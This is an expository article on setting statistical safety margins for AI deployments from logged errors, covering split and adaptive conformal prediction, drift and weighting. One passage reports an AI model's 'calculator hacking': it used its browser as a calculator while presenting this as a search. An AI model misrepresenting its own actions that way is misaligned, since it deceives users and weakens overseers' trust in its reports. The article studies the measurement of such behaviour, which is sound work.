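# Setting safety margins for AI deployments from logged prediction errors

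## Predictions, logged errors and what a valid margin means

A safety margin for an AI deployment is an allowance that the operator adds to a prediction about the system before relying on it, such as how long the system will take, what it will cost, how close a vehicle will pass to an obstacle, or how often a chatbot will give a forbidden answer. An operator who records each prediction with its outcome can use the differences to set later margins. How well this works depends on how closely future errors resemble past ones, which is often in doubt for AI systems because the model, its users and its tools keep changing.

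### A log of running times

Take a company that gives software jobs overnight to an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a terminal or a browser. Before each job the operator asks the agent for a forecast of the running time, and afterwards notes how long the job took. Other work needs the machine in the morning, so the operator must decide how many minutes to reserve. The log so far, with invented figures in minutes:

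| Date | Job | Predicted | Observed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sept | Fix a failing test | 15 | 10 | −5 | 0.67 |
| 2 Sept | Update a library | 20 | 26 | +6 | 1.30 |
| 3 Sept | Write documentation | 15 | 12 | −3 | 0.80 |
| 4 Sept | Convert a database | 40 | 60 | +20 | 1.50 |
| 7 Sept | Add a search box | 30 | 24 | −6 | 0.80 |
| 8 Sept | Fix a failing test | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0.90 |

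The *prediction error* is either the observed value minus the predicted value or the observed value divided by the predicted value. A larger error always means worse, so where a small observed value is dangerous, as with the distance to a pedestrian, the operator subtracts the observed value from the predicted one instead. The *log* is the dated record of predictions and outcomes, and the *margin* is the allowance added to a prediction or the factor that multiplies it.

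If the operator chooses a margin of 6 minutes, a forecast of 30 minutes leads to a reservation of 36. An *exceedance*, known as an exception in bank rules, is a case where the observed value is worse than the prediction plus its margin. In the log above, a 6-minute margin has one exceedance, the database job. The library update does not count because it took exactly the 26 minutes reserved. *Coverage* is the share or probability of cases without an exceedance, here five in six. The *target exceedance rate*, written α, is the share of cases in which the operator accepts an exceedance. The target coverage is 1 − α, or 90% when α is 10%.

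Real forecasts of this kind miss by a lot. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, then timed separate runs with no time limit. The typical error, whether too high or too low, was a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Fable 5.1. Most forecasts were too high: 83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. For someone reserving time, the direction of the error matters more than its size, because only low forecasts cause overruns. With no margin, Sol would have overrun on at most 17% of tasks, and Fable, whose typical error was the smallest, on up to 37%. Cost is also hard to forecast. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares coding agents' forecasts of their own token use (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill) with their actual use, and reports that every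 model tested had difficulty with the task.

Whether to measure errors as differences or ratios depends on how they grow with the quantity being predicted. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a coding agent 2,700 times on five tasks and found that the spread in dollars between identical runs rose almost in proportion to the average cost. This favours a ratio, because a flat dollar allowance would be too large for cheap jobs and too small for expensive ones. Smékal uses a "budget multiplier", the factor by which to inflate a predicted cost so that the true cost stays below the inflated figure in 90% of settings, where a setting is one combination of task description and thinking effort. The multiplier was 1.9 after one trial run on a new task and still 1.7 after ten. Identical runs also varied around their average cost by a factor of about 1.34, so a budget for a single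 run probably needs a larger margin than the multiplier gives.

Some systems build the safety margin into the forecast. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) describes a carbon-aware scheduler that splits an agent's task into phases, makes a deliberately conservative estimate for each, and reserves the sum before the deadline. An operator who logs such forecasts should expect mostly negative errors, and adding a margin to the forecasts may apply the same caution twice.

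### Margins on a rate

Each finished job adds one error to the log when the forecast is of time, cost or distance, but a rate, such as incidents per 100,000 responses, has to be measured over many responses. OpenAI forecasts rates by deployment simulation. It takes recorded conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and runs an automated grader over the replies to count misbehaviour. After release, it runs the same grader on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports that most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the realised rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the realised rate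 was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, so even a tenfold margin would not have covered it.

For a margin on a rate, an exceedance is a whole deployment (or a whole month, or one category of misbehaviour) whose rate passes the limit, not a single bad response. The operator chooses the limit and α separately. With a limit of 20 incidents per 100,000 and α at 10%, up to 10% of deployments may have a rate above 20 per 100,000.

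Such a log also grows slowly. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but their comparison of forecast and realised rates has only 60 entries, from 20 categories in three releases. More conversations make each entry more precise without adding entries. The observed rate is also an estimate, and a ratio is unusable when the count is zero, so the team added half an incident to every count and one to every number of responses before dividing. Their error measure treats a forecast 21 times too low the same as one 21 times too high, so an operator setting a margin also has to record the direction of each error.

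### Exchangeability, and how a learned system breaks it

Drawing conclusions about a seventh error from six past ones requires an assumption about how they are related. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the seven errors, whatever their values, are equally likely to arrive in any order. The seventh error is then equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being the largest is one in seven, ignoring ties. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If the machine happens to be slow all month, for example, all seven errors rise together, so they are not independent, but every order is still equally likely.

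If errors are exchangeable, their distribution does not depend on their dates. *Drift* is any change over time in that distribution, and it can have several causes in a learned system.

Users and their inputs change from month to month. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, privacy updates and seasonal habits among the causes. In their data, the misbehaviour rate of the median category varied more within a deployment than between consecutive deployments. However, the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) also changed during those deployments, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

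The model also changes, sometimes without notice. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered (safety filters, default settings, infrastructure), from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers also update a model's weights while customers keep calling the same address. There is fairly good evidence that behaviour changes over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises it, including a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed while the model's name stayed the same.

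Replacing the agent can invalidate a margin on running time in particular, because the agent both forecasts the time and affects how long the task takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models' estimates before agentic tasks were five to ten times too long. An operator with a log like that might sensibly reserve a fifth of the time the agent forecasts. The same rule would have cut short most of Fable 5.1's jobs in the AgentTime runs, where its forecasts were on average only about 1.3 times too long. The two papers used different tasks and prompts, so the comparison is only illustrative.

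The operator controls the prompts and tools, and changing them also changes the errors. Smékal found that cutting a full task description down to a bare user story raised costs by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task. Telling the agent how much time it has can also change what the log records. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for sixteen times as much working time on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. The effects of such changes are also hard to separate from those of model changes. *CARE* (2026), which covers a customer-service agent in production, notes that changes to the surrounding software overlapped with model updates, so the trend across versions can't be attributed to the model alone.

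The grader may change while the deployed system stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4o as the evaluator. An effect present in all eight runs in May 2026 was absent from all eight in June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name. The paper attributes this to a silent update, which is plausible but is an inference from one case. Slower changes are fairly common. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items day after day, and for four of the model settings the scores of presidential actions moved by 0.46 to 0.62 over 25 days. Those settings differed from other models on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88, so switching graders changed the scores more than waiting 25 days did. OpenAI freezes its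 grader's prompt before release, but if an operator uses another company's model as the grader, that company can still replace the model after the operator freezes the prompt.

### Four meanings of "valid"

The claim that a margin is valid at 90% is ambiguous even when nothing drifts.

A 90% margin can mean 90% coverage averaged over possible logs. If many operators each had a log from the same process, set their margins by the same rule and ran one more job, 90% of them would avoid an exceedance. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Split conformal prediction, which sets the margin at a ranked past error, guarantees it under exchangeability.

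An operator has only one log and wants to know the coverage given that log. Suppose it contains nine independent errors and the margin equals the largest. Averaged over logs, coverage is 90%, because a tenth error would be the largest of the ten one time in ten. But the chance that all nine errors came from the mildest 80% of the distribution is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so roughly one operator in seven or eight has a margin whose true coverage is below 80% and cannot tell from the log. Longer logs reduce this variation. By the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues, 99 errors bring the standard deviation of true coverage down to about 3 percentage points. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) also treats coverage given the log as a separate guarantee from marginal coverage, which is the average over logs. The guarantee for a given log requires independent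 errors from one distribution, and exchangeability alone is not enough.

On a third reading, a margin is valid if the share of exceedances settles at α over many consecutive jobs. This can hold under any drift, but it can also be worthless. An operator who repeatedly reserved unlimited time for nine jobs and none for the tenth would have an exceedance rate of exactly 10%.

The strictest reading requires coverage at each moment, given everything observed so far, or for each kind of case. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, explain why the long-run and moment-by-moment readings diverge. A margin with exactly 90% coverage on every one of 1,000 independent jobs would produce about 100 exceedances, give or take 9 or 10 by chance. A rule that holds the count closer to 100 has to widen or narrow the margin on some jobs just to correct the count. According to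 *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), marginal validity also leaves room for wide differences between subgroups. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, describe six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average validity, 62.5%. Some of them fail in a pattern that follows fog or winding roads, so a passenger who knows the pattern, and not just the average, can tell beforehand when to stay at home.

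Return to the overnight jobs, with α at 10% and invented figures for five weeks of 20 jobs each:

| | Jobs | Exceedances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, small repairs | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Week 5, database conversions | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All five weeks | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The margin meets its target exactly over the whole period but fails badly in week 5. If the same conversions had been spread out at four a week, each week would have looked fine, with about two exceedances in 20, even though conversions still overran 40% of the time.

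Four views compete on how an operator should set the margin when errors may drift:

- Take it from the ranked past errors and leave it fixed, since the log is the best evidence there is about the next error.
- Correct it after every outcome, wider after an exceedance and narrower otherwise, as adaptive conformal inference does, and stop assuming that errors stay the same.
- Trust the fixed margin until a monitor raises an alarm, for instance a test martingale, a running score that is unlikely ever to grow large unless the assumption under test is false.
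- Base it on something other than the log, because the errors that matter most may never have happened yet.

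## The case for a fixed margin taken from past errors

An operator rarely knows every reason why a forecast goes wrong. The agent in the overnight example may allow too little time for slow test suites, or overlook that a library has to compile first. Listing such faults and estimating the effect of each would require a theory of the agent that nobody has. An operator who takes the margin from the log can skip this work. Each logged error is the combined effect of all the faults that mattered on that job, known or unknown, and over many jobs the faults appear in the log about as often as they do in practice. If the next job comes from the same process, the operator can use the ranked errors to estimate how large its error is likely to be. The log misses only faults too rare to have occurred during the logging period.

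The argument holds no matter how opaque the predictor is. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, applied it to solvers for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Such a solver often finds the best plan early and then spends most of its time proving that no better one exists. They trained a neural network to estimate how far the current plan is from the best one, and set the stopping threshold from the network's record on problems already solved, without having to find out where the network errs. On six families of problems, this cut solving time by more than 60% while guaranteeing a 95% probability that the plan would be within 0.1% of the best. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution as the old ones.

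"Fixed" means the operator does not change the margin in response to the latest error that exceeded it. The operator can still recompute the margin from a longer log every few months.

### Contingency allowances in large projects

Builders of railways and bridges have set margins from past errors for about twenty years. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed their method, reference class forecasting, from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who advised forecasters to look at how similar projects turned out before studying the details of their own. The planner collects finished projects of the same kind, divides each one's final cost by its forecast cost, and multiplies the new forecast by a chosen percentile of those ratios.

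In guidance for the UK Department for Transport in 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI derived such uplifts from past overruns. A rail project needed 40% on top of its forecast cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The uplifts were applied early on to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which had a base estimate of £255 million. Its promoters had added about 25% for contingencies, which gave roughly £320 million, while the 57% uplift gave £400 million.

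The UK Treasury's 2003 guidance on optimism bias also relies on past overruns, taken from a review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The starting uplift on capital cost is 24% for standard buildings and 200% for equipment and software development. Planners may reduce it as they show that they have dealt with the usual causes of overrun. These percentages come without a distribution, so planners can't tell from them how often a project would still overrun after the uplift. The reductions also depend on the planners' own judgement, which the outside record was meant to replace.

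The precedent shows that large organisations can use margins taken from past errors. It is weaker evidence that such margins remain adequate despite drift, because railway construction methods change slowly, while an AI provider may replace a model several times a year.

### The split conformal margin

Split conformal prediction turns the same idea into a rule with a proof. The operator needs a log of n errors from jobs that played no part in building or tuning the predictor. (The "split" is between the data used for the predictor and the data used for the margin.)

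Suppose the operator sets the margin at the k-th smallest logged error. The next job avoids an exceedance if its error is no larger than that. Now put the new error together with the n old ones and rank all n + 1. Without ties, the new error is at or below the k-th smallest old error exactly when its own rank is k or lower. Under exchangeability each of the n + 1 ranks is equally likely, so the probability of this is k/(n + 1). To reach a coverage of at least 1 − α, the operator needs k to be at least (n + 1)(1 − α), and therefore takes the error of rank

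⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the proof in this form and add that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage.

The "+ 1" matters most in short logs. With 20 errors and a 95% target, the formula gives rank 20, the largest error. An operator who took the 19th smallest instead, since 19 is 95% of 20, would get coverage of only 19/21, or 90.5%.

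With 199 errors and α at 5%, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest difference between observed and predicted time is 25 minutes, the operator reserves 65 minutes for a job with a forecast of 40. The derivation does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or the forecasts to be accurate. If the forecasts are poor, the margin is still valid, but it is large and the operator has to reserve more time.

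Some logs are too short for the target coverage. A 99% margin requires at least 99 logged outcomes, because the rank (n + 1) × 0.99 must not exceed n, and a 99.9% margin requires 999. When the rank exceeds n, only an infinite margin has the guarantee, and *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) defines the margin as infinite in that case. In one of the paper's simulations with 16 logged errors, the 95% margin was infinite and so covered every case. The log of six overnight jobs is too short even for a 90% margin, which requires nine outcomes. OpenAI's 60 pairs of forecast and realised rates could support about 98% coverage at most, if they were exchangeable.

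### Confidence from a single log

The 95% in the example is marginal coverage, the average over possible logs. Coverage from a single log can be higher or lower, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives its exact distribution when the errors are independent. If the margin is the m-th smallest of n errors, coverage follows a Beta(m, n − m + 1) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. For the 190th of 199 errors, this is Beta(190, 10), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Most operators with such a log therefore have a true coverage between 92% and 98%, and a little under half have less than 95%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) tabulates how long a log must be to keep coverage within a chosen tolerance.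 Reducing the standard deviation from 1.5 points to half a point, for example, means increasing the log from 199 outcomes to about 1,900.

An operator who cannot accept an even chance of falling short can use a tolerance limit, which the statistician Samuel Wilks introduced in 1941. The operator chooses what share of cases the margin should cover and with what confidence. The simplest version sets the margin at the largest logged error. That margin covers less than 95% of cases only if every logged error came from the smallest 95% of the distribution. For 59 independent errors, the probability of this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, so the largest of them covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence. With 58 errors the probability is 5.1%, which is slightly too high. Covering 99% of cases with the same confidence takes 299 errors, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%. Nuclear engineers use the 59-case rule for reactor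 accidents, running a simulation 59 times and treating the highest temperature as the bound.

A margin set at the single worst error depends heavily on one bad night. With 93 errors, the operator can use the second largest for the same 95/95 guarantee, and with 199, the fifth largest, which is the 195th smallest. In the running example, requiring 95% confidence moves the margin from the 190th smallest error to the 195th. This may add many minutes if the worst errors in the log are far apart.

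### Choosing α from costs

Split conformal prediction leaves α to the operator, and costs can settle it. Suppose each minute of overrun costs 19 times as much as each minute reserved and not used. Adding one more minute to the margin saves 19 units if the job would have run past the present margin, and wastes 1 unit if not. With an exceedance probability of p, the expected saving is 19p and the expected waste is 1 − p. The extra minute pays for itself as long as 19p is larger, and the two are equal when p is 1/20. The margin therefore belongs at the 95th percentile of the errors. In general,

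α = cost of a unit of excess ÷ (cost of a unit of excess + cost of a unit of shortfall).

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to stock. The rule can also be used to infer relative costs from an existing margin. A government that budgets its railways at the 80th percentile is acting as if a pound of overrun cost four times as much as a pound budgeted but not spent. An operator for whom a shortfall is 99 times as bad as an excess of the same size needs an α of 1%, which requires at least 99 past outcomes.

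The rule assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the overrun. But if the morning's work misses its slot as soon as the job is one minute late, the whole loss comes with that minute. If a missed morning is as bad as 600 idle minutes, the operator should then keep adding minutes of margin as long as each one lowers the probability of an overrun by more than 1/600. The stopping point depends on how the errors are distributed around the margin, so the cost ratio alone no longer determines α.

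### Scaling the margin to the job

A flat margin of 25 minutes is large for a spelling correction and small for a database conversion. The operator can do better by scaling the margin to an estimate of each job's difficulty, meaning how far off its forecast is likely to be. The estimate could be the spread of five repeated forecasts or a formula based on the number of files involved. The operator divides each logged error by the difficulty of its job, takes the scaled error at the usual rank, and multiplies it by the difficulty of the next job. If the 190th smallest scaled error is 1.8, a repair with difficulty 5 gets a margin of 9 minutes and a conversion with difficulty 20 gets 36. Measuring errors as ratios, which suits Smékal's coding costs, works much the same way, with the forecast itself as the measure of difficulty.

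Scaling errors by estimated difficulty preserves the guarantee even if the estimates are useless, because the scaled errors are still exchangeable if the jobs are. Useless estimates only make the margin too wide for some jobs and too narrow for others. The operator has to choose the difficulty formula first, using other data, because a formula tuned on the logged jobs would make their scaled errors smaller than those of new jobs.

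A related method has a model predict a high percentile of the running time directly and logs how much the observed time exceeds that prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that scores of this kind often lead to tighter intervals in practice.

### How much coverage drift can cost

Everything so far assumes exchangeability, which drift breaks. Barber and colleagues bounded the damage using the *total variation distance* between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

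Swapping a logged job's error with the new job's error gives a second sequence of errors. The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the original and swapped sequences, averaged over the logged jobs. A logged job adds nothing to this bound if the swap would be undetectable. When the jobs are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the error distributions of the logged job and the new one. The bound depends on the errors and not on the inputs, so a change in the kind of work adds nothing to it if the forecasts stay just as accurate.

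Suppose a log covers 199 jobs, the provider updated the model after job 150, and the update moved the distribution of errors by a distance of 0.1. Coverage could then fall by at most 2 × 0.1 × 150/200, or 15 percentage points, so a 95% margin might cover as little as 80% of cases. If the update made the errors smaller, coverage would rise instead. Barber and colleagues point out that the operator cannot tell in advance which will happen.

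The loss is also in percentage points, not a proportion, so a two-point loss matters little to an operator with an α of 20% but can triple the exceedances of an operator with an α of 1%.

### Giving recent errors more weight

The operator can give recent errors more weight. In the weighted version of the method, the coming job has weight 1, the latest logged error has weight ρ (slightly below 1), the one before it has weight ρ², and so on. The operator adds up the weights, starting from the smallest error, and sets the margin at the error where the running total reaches 1 − α of the total weight. The coming job's weight is added last, as if its error were infinite. In the bound, each distance now counts in proportion to its weight.

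With ρ at 0.97, the 150 jobs from before the update have about 22% of the total weight instead of 75%, and the bound on the loss falls from 15 points to about 4. But the effective sample size, commonly calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 199 to about 65, which makes the margin less stable. Discounting old errors this quickly to follow drift also rules out the strictest coverage targets. The coming job itself holds 3% of the weight, so targets above about 97% lead to an infinite margin however long the log grows.

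Barber and colleagues tested the method on the transfer of electricity between two Australian states, using 3,444 readings from the late 1990s, a coverage target of 90%, and intervals recomputed at every reading. With equal weights, coverage was 85.2%, and much of the shortfall fell in one long stretch when the transfers were noisier. With weights that shrank by 1% per reading, coverage was 89.0% and the intervals were about 7% wider. When they also refitted the forecasting model with more weight on recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were about 7% narrower than with equal weights. When they shuffled the readings into random order, the equal-weight method reached 89.9%, so the order of the data had caused the shortfall. These runs used full conformal prediction, which takes more computation than the split version because it refits the model for each candidate outcome.

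The refitted model may be the most useful part of the result for an operator, because a better forecast can restore coverage while reducing slack, whereas weighting the errors restores it by adding slack.

To pick sensible weights, the operator has to know roughly how errors change, gradually or in jumps, and has to choose ρ before looking at the errors. To put a number on the remaining loss of coverage, the operator also has to know the size of the drift. If the distribution moves by at most ε per job, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 3.3 percentage points when ε is 0.0005 and ρ is 0.97. If the distribution changed completely k jobs ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ, which is still 22 points after fifty jobs with the same ρ. The operator would need some way to learn ε, and Barber and colleagues leave open whether the data themselves can show if coverage is likely to hold.

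### Reweighting for a changed mix of work

Sometimes the operator knows exactly what has changed. Suppose that 160 of 200 logged jobs were repairs and 40 were conversions, and that next month's jobs will be split evenly between the two. Conversions will then be 2.5 times as common as in the log, and repairs 0.625 times as common. Tibshirani and colleagues showed that weighting the logged errors and the new job by these ratios restores the full coverage guarantee. The weighting reduces the effective sample size from 200 to 128.

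Their test used sound measurements from 1,503 NASA experiments on wing sections, over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary split conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 90.2% of cases when the new inputs resembled the old. It covered 82.2% after the team resampled the test cases to favour certain frequencies and airflow conditions. Weights equal to the true ratios brought average coverage back to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller.

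This repair requires more knowledge than weighting by date. The operator has to know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, or estimate it from a large number of new inputs. Every kind of new job must also have had some chance of appearing in the log. And the errors for a given kind of job must be distributed as before, so the method can handle an increase in conversions but not a new model that is worse at them. If the operator gets the ratios wrong, the guarantee is lost even when nothing has drifted, whereas weights by date that are fixed in advance would keep it.

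The new mix of work must also be independent of the log, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. If an operator sees conversions overrun and then sends the agent only repairs, the new inputs depend on the logged errors, and the standard weights no longer apply.

A margin can cause such feedback by itself. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied a controller that hands over to a cautious backup when a learned estimate of safety falls to zero. They logged how much the estimate had overstated safety and subtracted a margin from the estimate. With the margin in place, the controller hands over earlier and so visits different states from those in the log. They acknowledge that exchangeability may therefore fail, so they run the system again with the margin in place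 and certify it on the new runs. The overnight agent calls for the same care if it can see its reservation, given how much longer the agents in AgentTime ran when asked for more working time.

### Errors that come in runs

Errors often cluster even without long-term drift. For example, a slow network may delay every job for a week and then recover. Neighbouring errors then resemble each other, which violates exchangeability, yet split conformal prediction tends to perform well on such data. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) explains why for a stationary series, in which any stretch of a given length has the same distribution whenever it occurs. Dependence between nearby errors mostly affects the few logged errors closest to the new job, and removing a few values from a long ranked list hardly changes its 95th percentile.

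Their bound on the loss of coverage, for a predictor built on separate data that does not draw on recent outcomes, is the smallest value over all gaps τ of

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ),

where β(τ) measures how far two stretches of the series are from independence when τ jobs lie between them. If errors with ten or more jobs between them are independent, β(10) is zero. The loss is then at most 10/200, or 5 points, with 199 logged errors, and half a point with 1,999. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues shrank only with the square root of τ/n. Barber and Pananjady also construct series in which the loss reaches roughly a quarter of their own bound, so nobody can improve it much without further assumptions.

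Two common arrangements raise the bound. If a forecast uses the last L outcomes, for example because the agent sees its recent running times, this adds about L to the τ in the fraction. If the operator built the predictor on the jobs just before the log begins, the earliest logged errors are not fully independent of the predictor, so the bound must also allow for a gap at the start of the log. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) adapts the jackknife, a method that refits the predictor with part of the data left out, to time series. This may suit operators with too few outcomes to split.

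The operator has to know that the series is stationary and roughly how many jobs it takes for the dependence to fade. A stationary series can include weeks of slow networks but not the arrival of a new model. Zhai and colleagues replace β with a different measure of dependence, which works for some simple series where β never fades, but their bound shrinks more slowly as the log grows. They also show that a good predictor can help. If it accounts for the slow swings in the data, its errors may be independent even though the observed values are not.

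A margin can have the right coverage on average and still be exceeded more or less often than intended in a given period. Zhai and colleagues simulated two standard models of series with calm and turbulent periods. Coverage over a following test period varied 1.40 times as much as it would with exchangeable errors in the first model, and 1.97 times as much in the second. A check that ignored the dependence between errors was designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but did so 16% of the time in the first model and 32% in the second. In an extreme case with very persistent errors, they set a 90% margin from about a million outcomes and applied it to a million more. Coverage was between 84.3% and 94.0% in the middle 95% of simulations.

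An operator who targets 90% coverage and finds 85% over a quarter therefore has to know how long bad spells usually last before concluding that the margin is wrong. Zhai and colleagues estimate this from the log. They cut it into blocks, set a margin on the first part of each block, check it on the part that follows, and compare the observed coverage with the spread of the results. In their extreme case, this check raised false alarms 5.65% of the time, while two standard methods did so about 44% of the time. On hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, a 90% margin had covered 91.2% of cases. A test that assumed exchangeability rejected that margin as miscalibrated, but the block method did not.

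## The case for a margin corrected after every outcome

An operator who sees too many exceedances of a fixed margin in a quarter has to work out whether the errors have drifted or the excess was due to chance. That question matters less if the margin widens after every exceedance and narrows after every other case, because a surplus of exceedances then widens the margin until they become rarer, whatever the cause. The operator doesn't have to assume anything about how the errors arise, but does need a prompt record of whether each one exceeded the margin.

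### Adjusting the level

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method now called adaptive conformal inference, or ACI. It keeps the ranked log of split conformal prediction but changes the level at which the operator reads it. The target α stays the same, while a working level α(t) changes from job to job:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − e(t)),

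where e(t) is 1 if job t was an exceedance and 0 if not, and γ is a small step size. A lower working level means a higher rank in the log and so a wider margin.

With a log of 199 errors, a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the first margin is the 180th smallest error. Each exceedance lowers the working level by 0.45 percentage points, and each job without one raises it by 0.05, so one exceedance offsets nine jobs without one. Ten exceedances in a row lower the level to 5.5% and raise the margin to the 189th smallest error. After 22 in a row, the required rank is 200, one more than the number of errors in the log, and the margin becomes infinite. The next job's error can't exceed that margin, so the level starts to rise again.

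Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of daily stock volatility with a 90% coverage target. Both the adaptive and non-adaptive versions recomputed their ranked errors each day from the previous 1,250 trading days, but only the adaptive version also adjusted the level. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the non-adaptive version fell far short of its target during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage, averaged over two-year stretches, stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès tested 12 stocks and present in detail four where the non-adaptive version clearly failed, so these four overstate how often an operator would need the correction. The adaptive version did well on all 12.

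They also tried responding to a weighted average of recent exceedances instead of the latest one. The level moved more smoothly, but the results were almost the same.

### Adjusting the margin directly

A simpler version does without the ranked log and moves the margin itself. If q(t) is the margin for job t, then

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α),

where the step size η is now in minutes, dollars or whatever unit the errors have. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) calls this "quantile tracking".

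The rule follows from the newsvendor costs used in the case for a fixed margin. With α at 10%, a minute of overrun costs 9 units and an idle minute costs 1. One more minute of margin would therefore have saved 9 units after an overrun, and one minute less would have saved 1 after any other job. The operator raises the margin after an overrun and lowers it after any other job, making each increase nine times as large as each decrease. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) writes this correction as a gradient step, a small move down the slope of the cost.

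With η at 2 minutes, an exceedance adds 1.8 minutes and any other outcome removes 0.2. Here are ten overnight jobs with invented errors, in minutes, where an early finish counts as an error of 0:

| Job | Margin | Error | Exceedance | Next margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4 | no | 9.8 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0 | no | 9.6 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 12 | yes | 11.4 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 7 | no | 11.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 15 | yes | 13.0 |
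| 6 | 13.0 | 14 | yes | 14.8 |
| 7 | 14.8 | 9 | no | 14.6 |
| 8 | 14.6 | 20 | yes | 16.4 |
| 9 | 16.4 | 11 | no | 16.2 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 16 | no | 16.0 |

A fixed margin of 10 minutes would have had six exceedances on these jobs, and the adaptive one has four. That is still far above the target of one in ten, because the margin started too low and rises by only 1.8 minutes after each exceedance, even if a job overruns the margin by 50 minutes. The margin falls even more slowly. If the errors shrank again, it would need 30 jobs without an exceedance to return from 16 minutes to 10.

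### Why the exceedance rate settles at α

The margin in the table rose by 6 minutes. There were four exceedances where the target allowed one, and three extra exceedances times a step of 2 minutes is also 6. This is true of any sequence of errors. Adding up the updates over T jobs gives

q(T+1) − q(1) = η × (number of exceedances − αT).

If the margin stays within a limited range, the left side is limited, and so is the number of surplus exceedances.

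Suppose every error lies between 0 and B. Once the margin reaches B, no error can exceed it, so it can only fall. It can therefore rise past B only in a single step from below, and never gets higher than B + η(1 − α). If it drops below 0, every error exceeds it, so it must rise, and it never gets lower than −ηα. The whole range has length B + η. Dividing by ηT gives the guarantee:

|exceedance rate − α| ≤ (B + η)/(ηT).

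The proof does not mention probability. It would hold even if an adversary who knew the margin chose each error.

For the overnight jobs, B is 60 minutes, because the operator stops any job an hour after its forecast finish. With η = 2, the bound is 31/T. After 1,000 jobs, the exceedance rate is within 0.031 of the target, so it lies between 6.9% and 13.1%. After 100 jobs, the bound is 0.31, which allows a rate of up to 41% and is of little use to the operator. It would be even less useful with only 60 outcomes, the number of pairs of forecast and realised rates from OpenAI.

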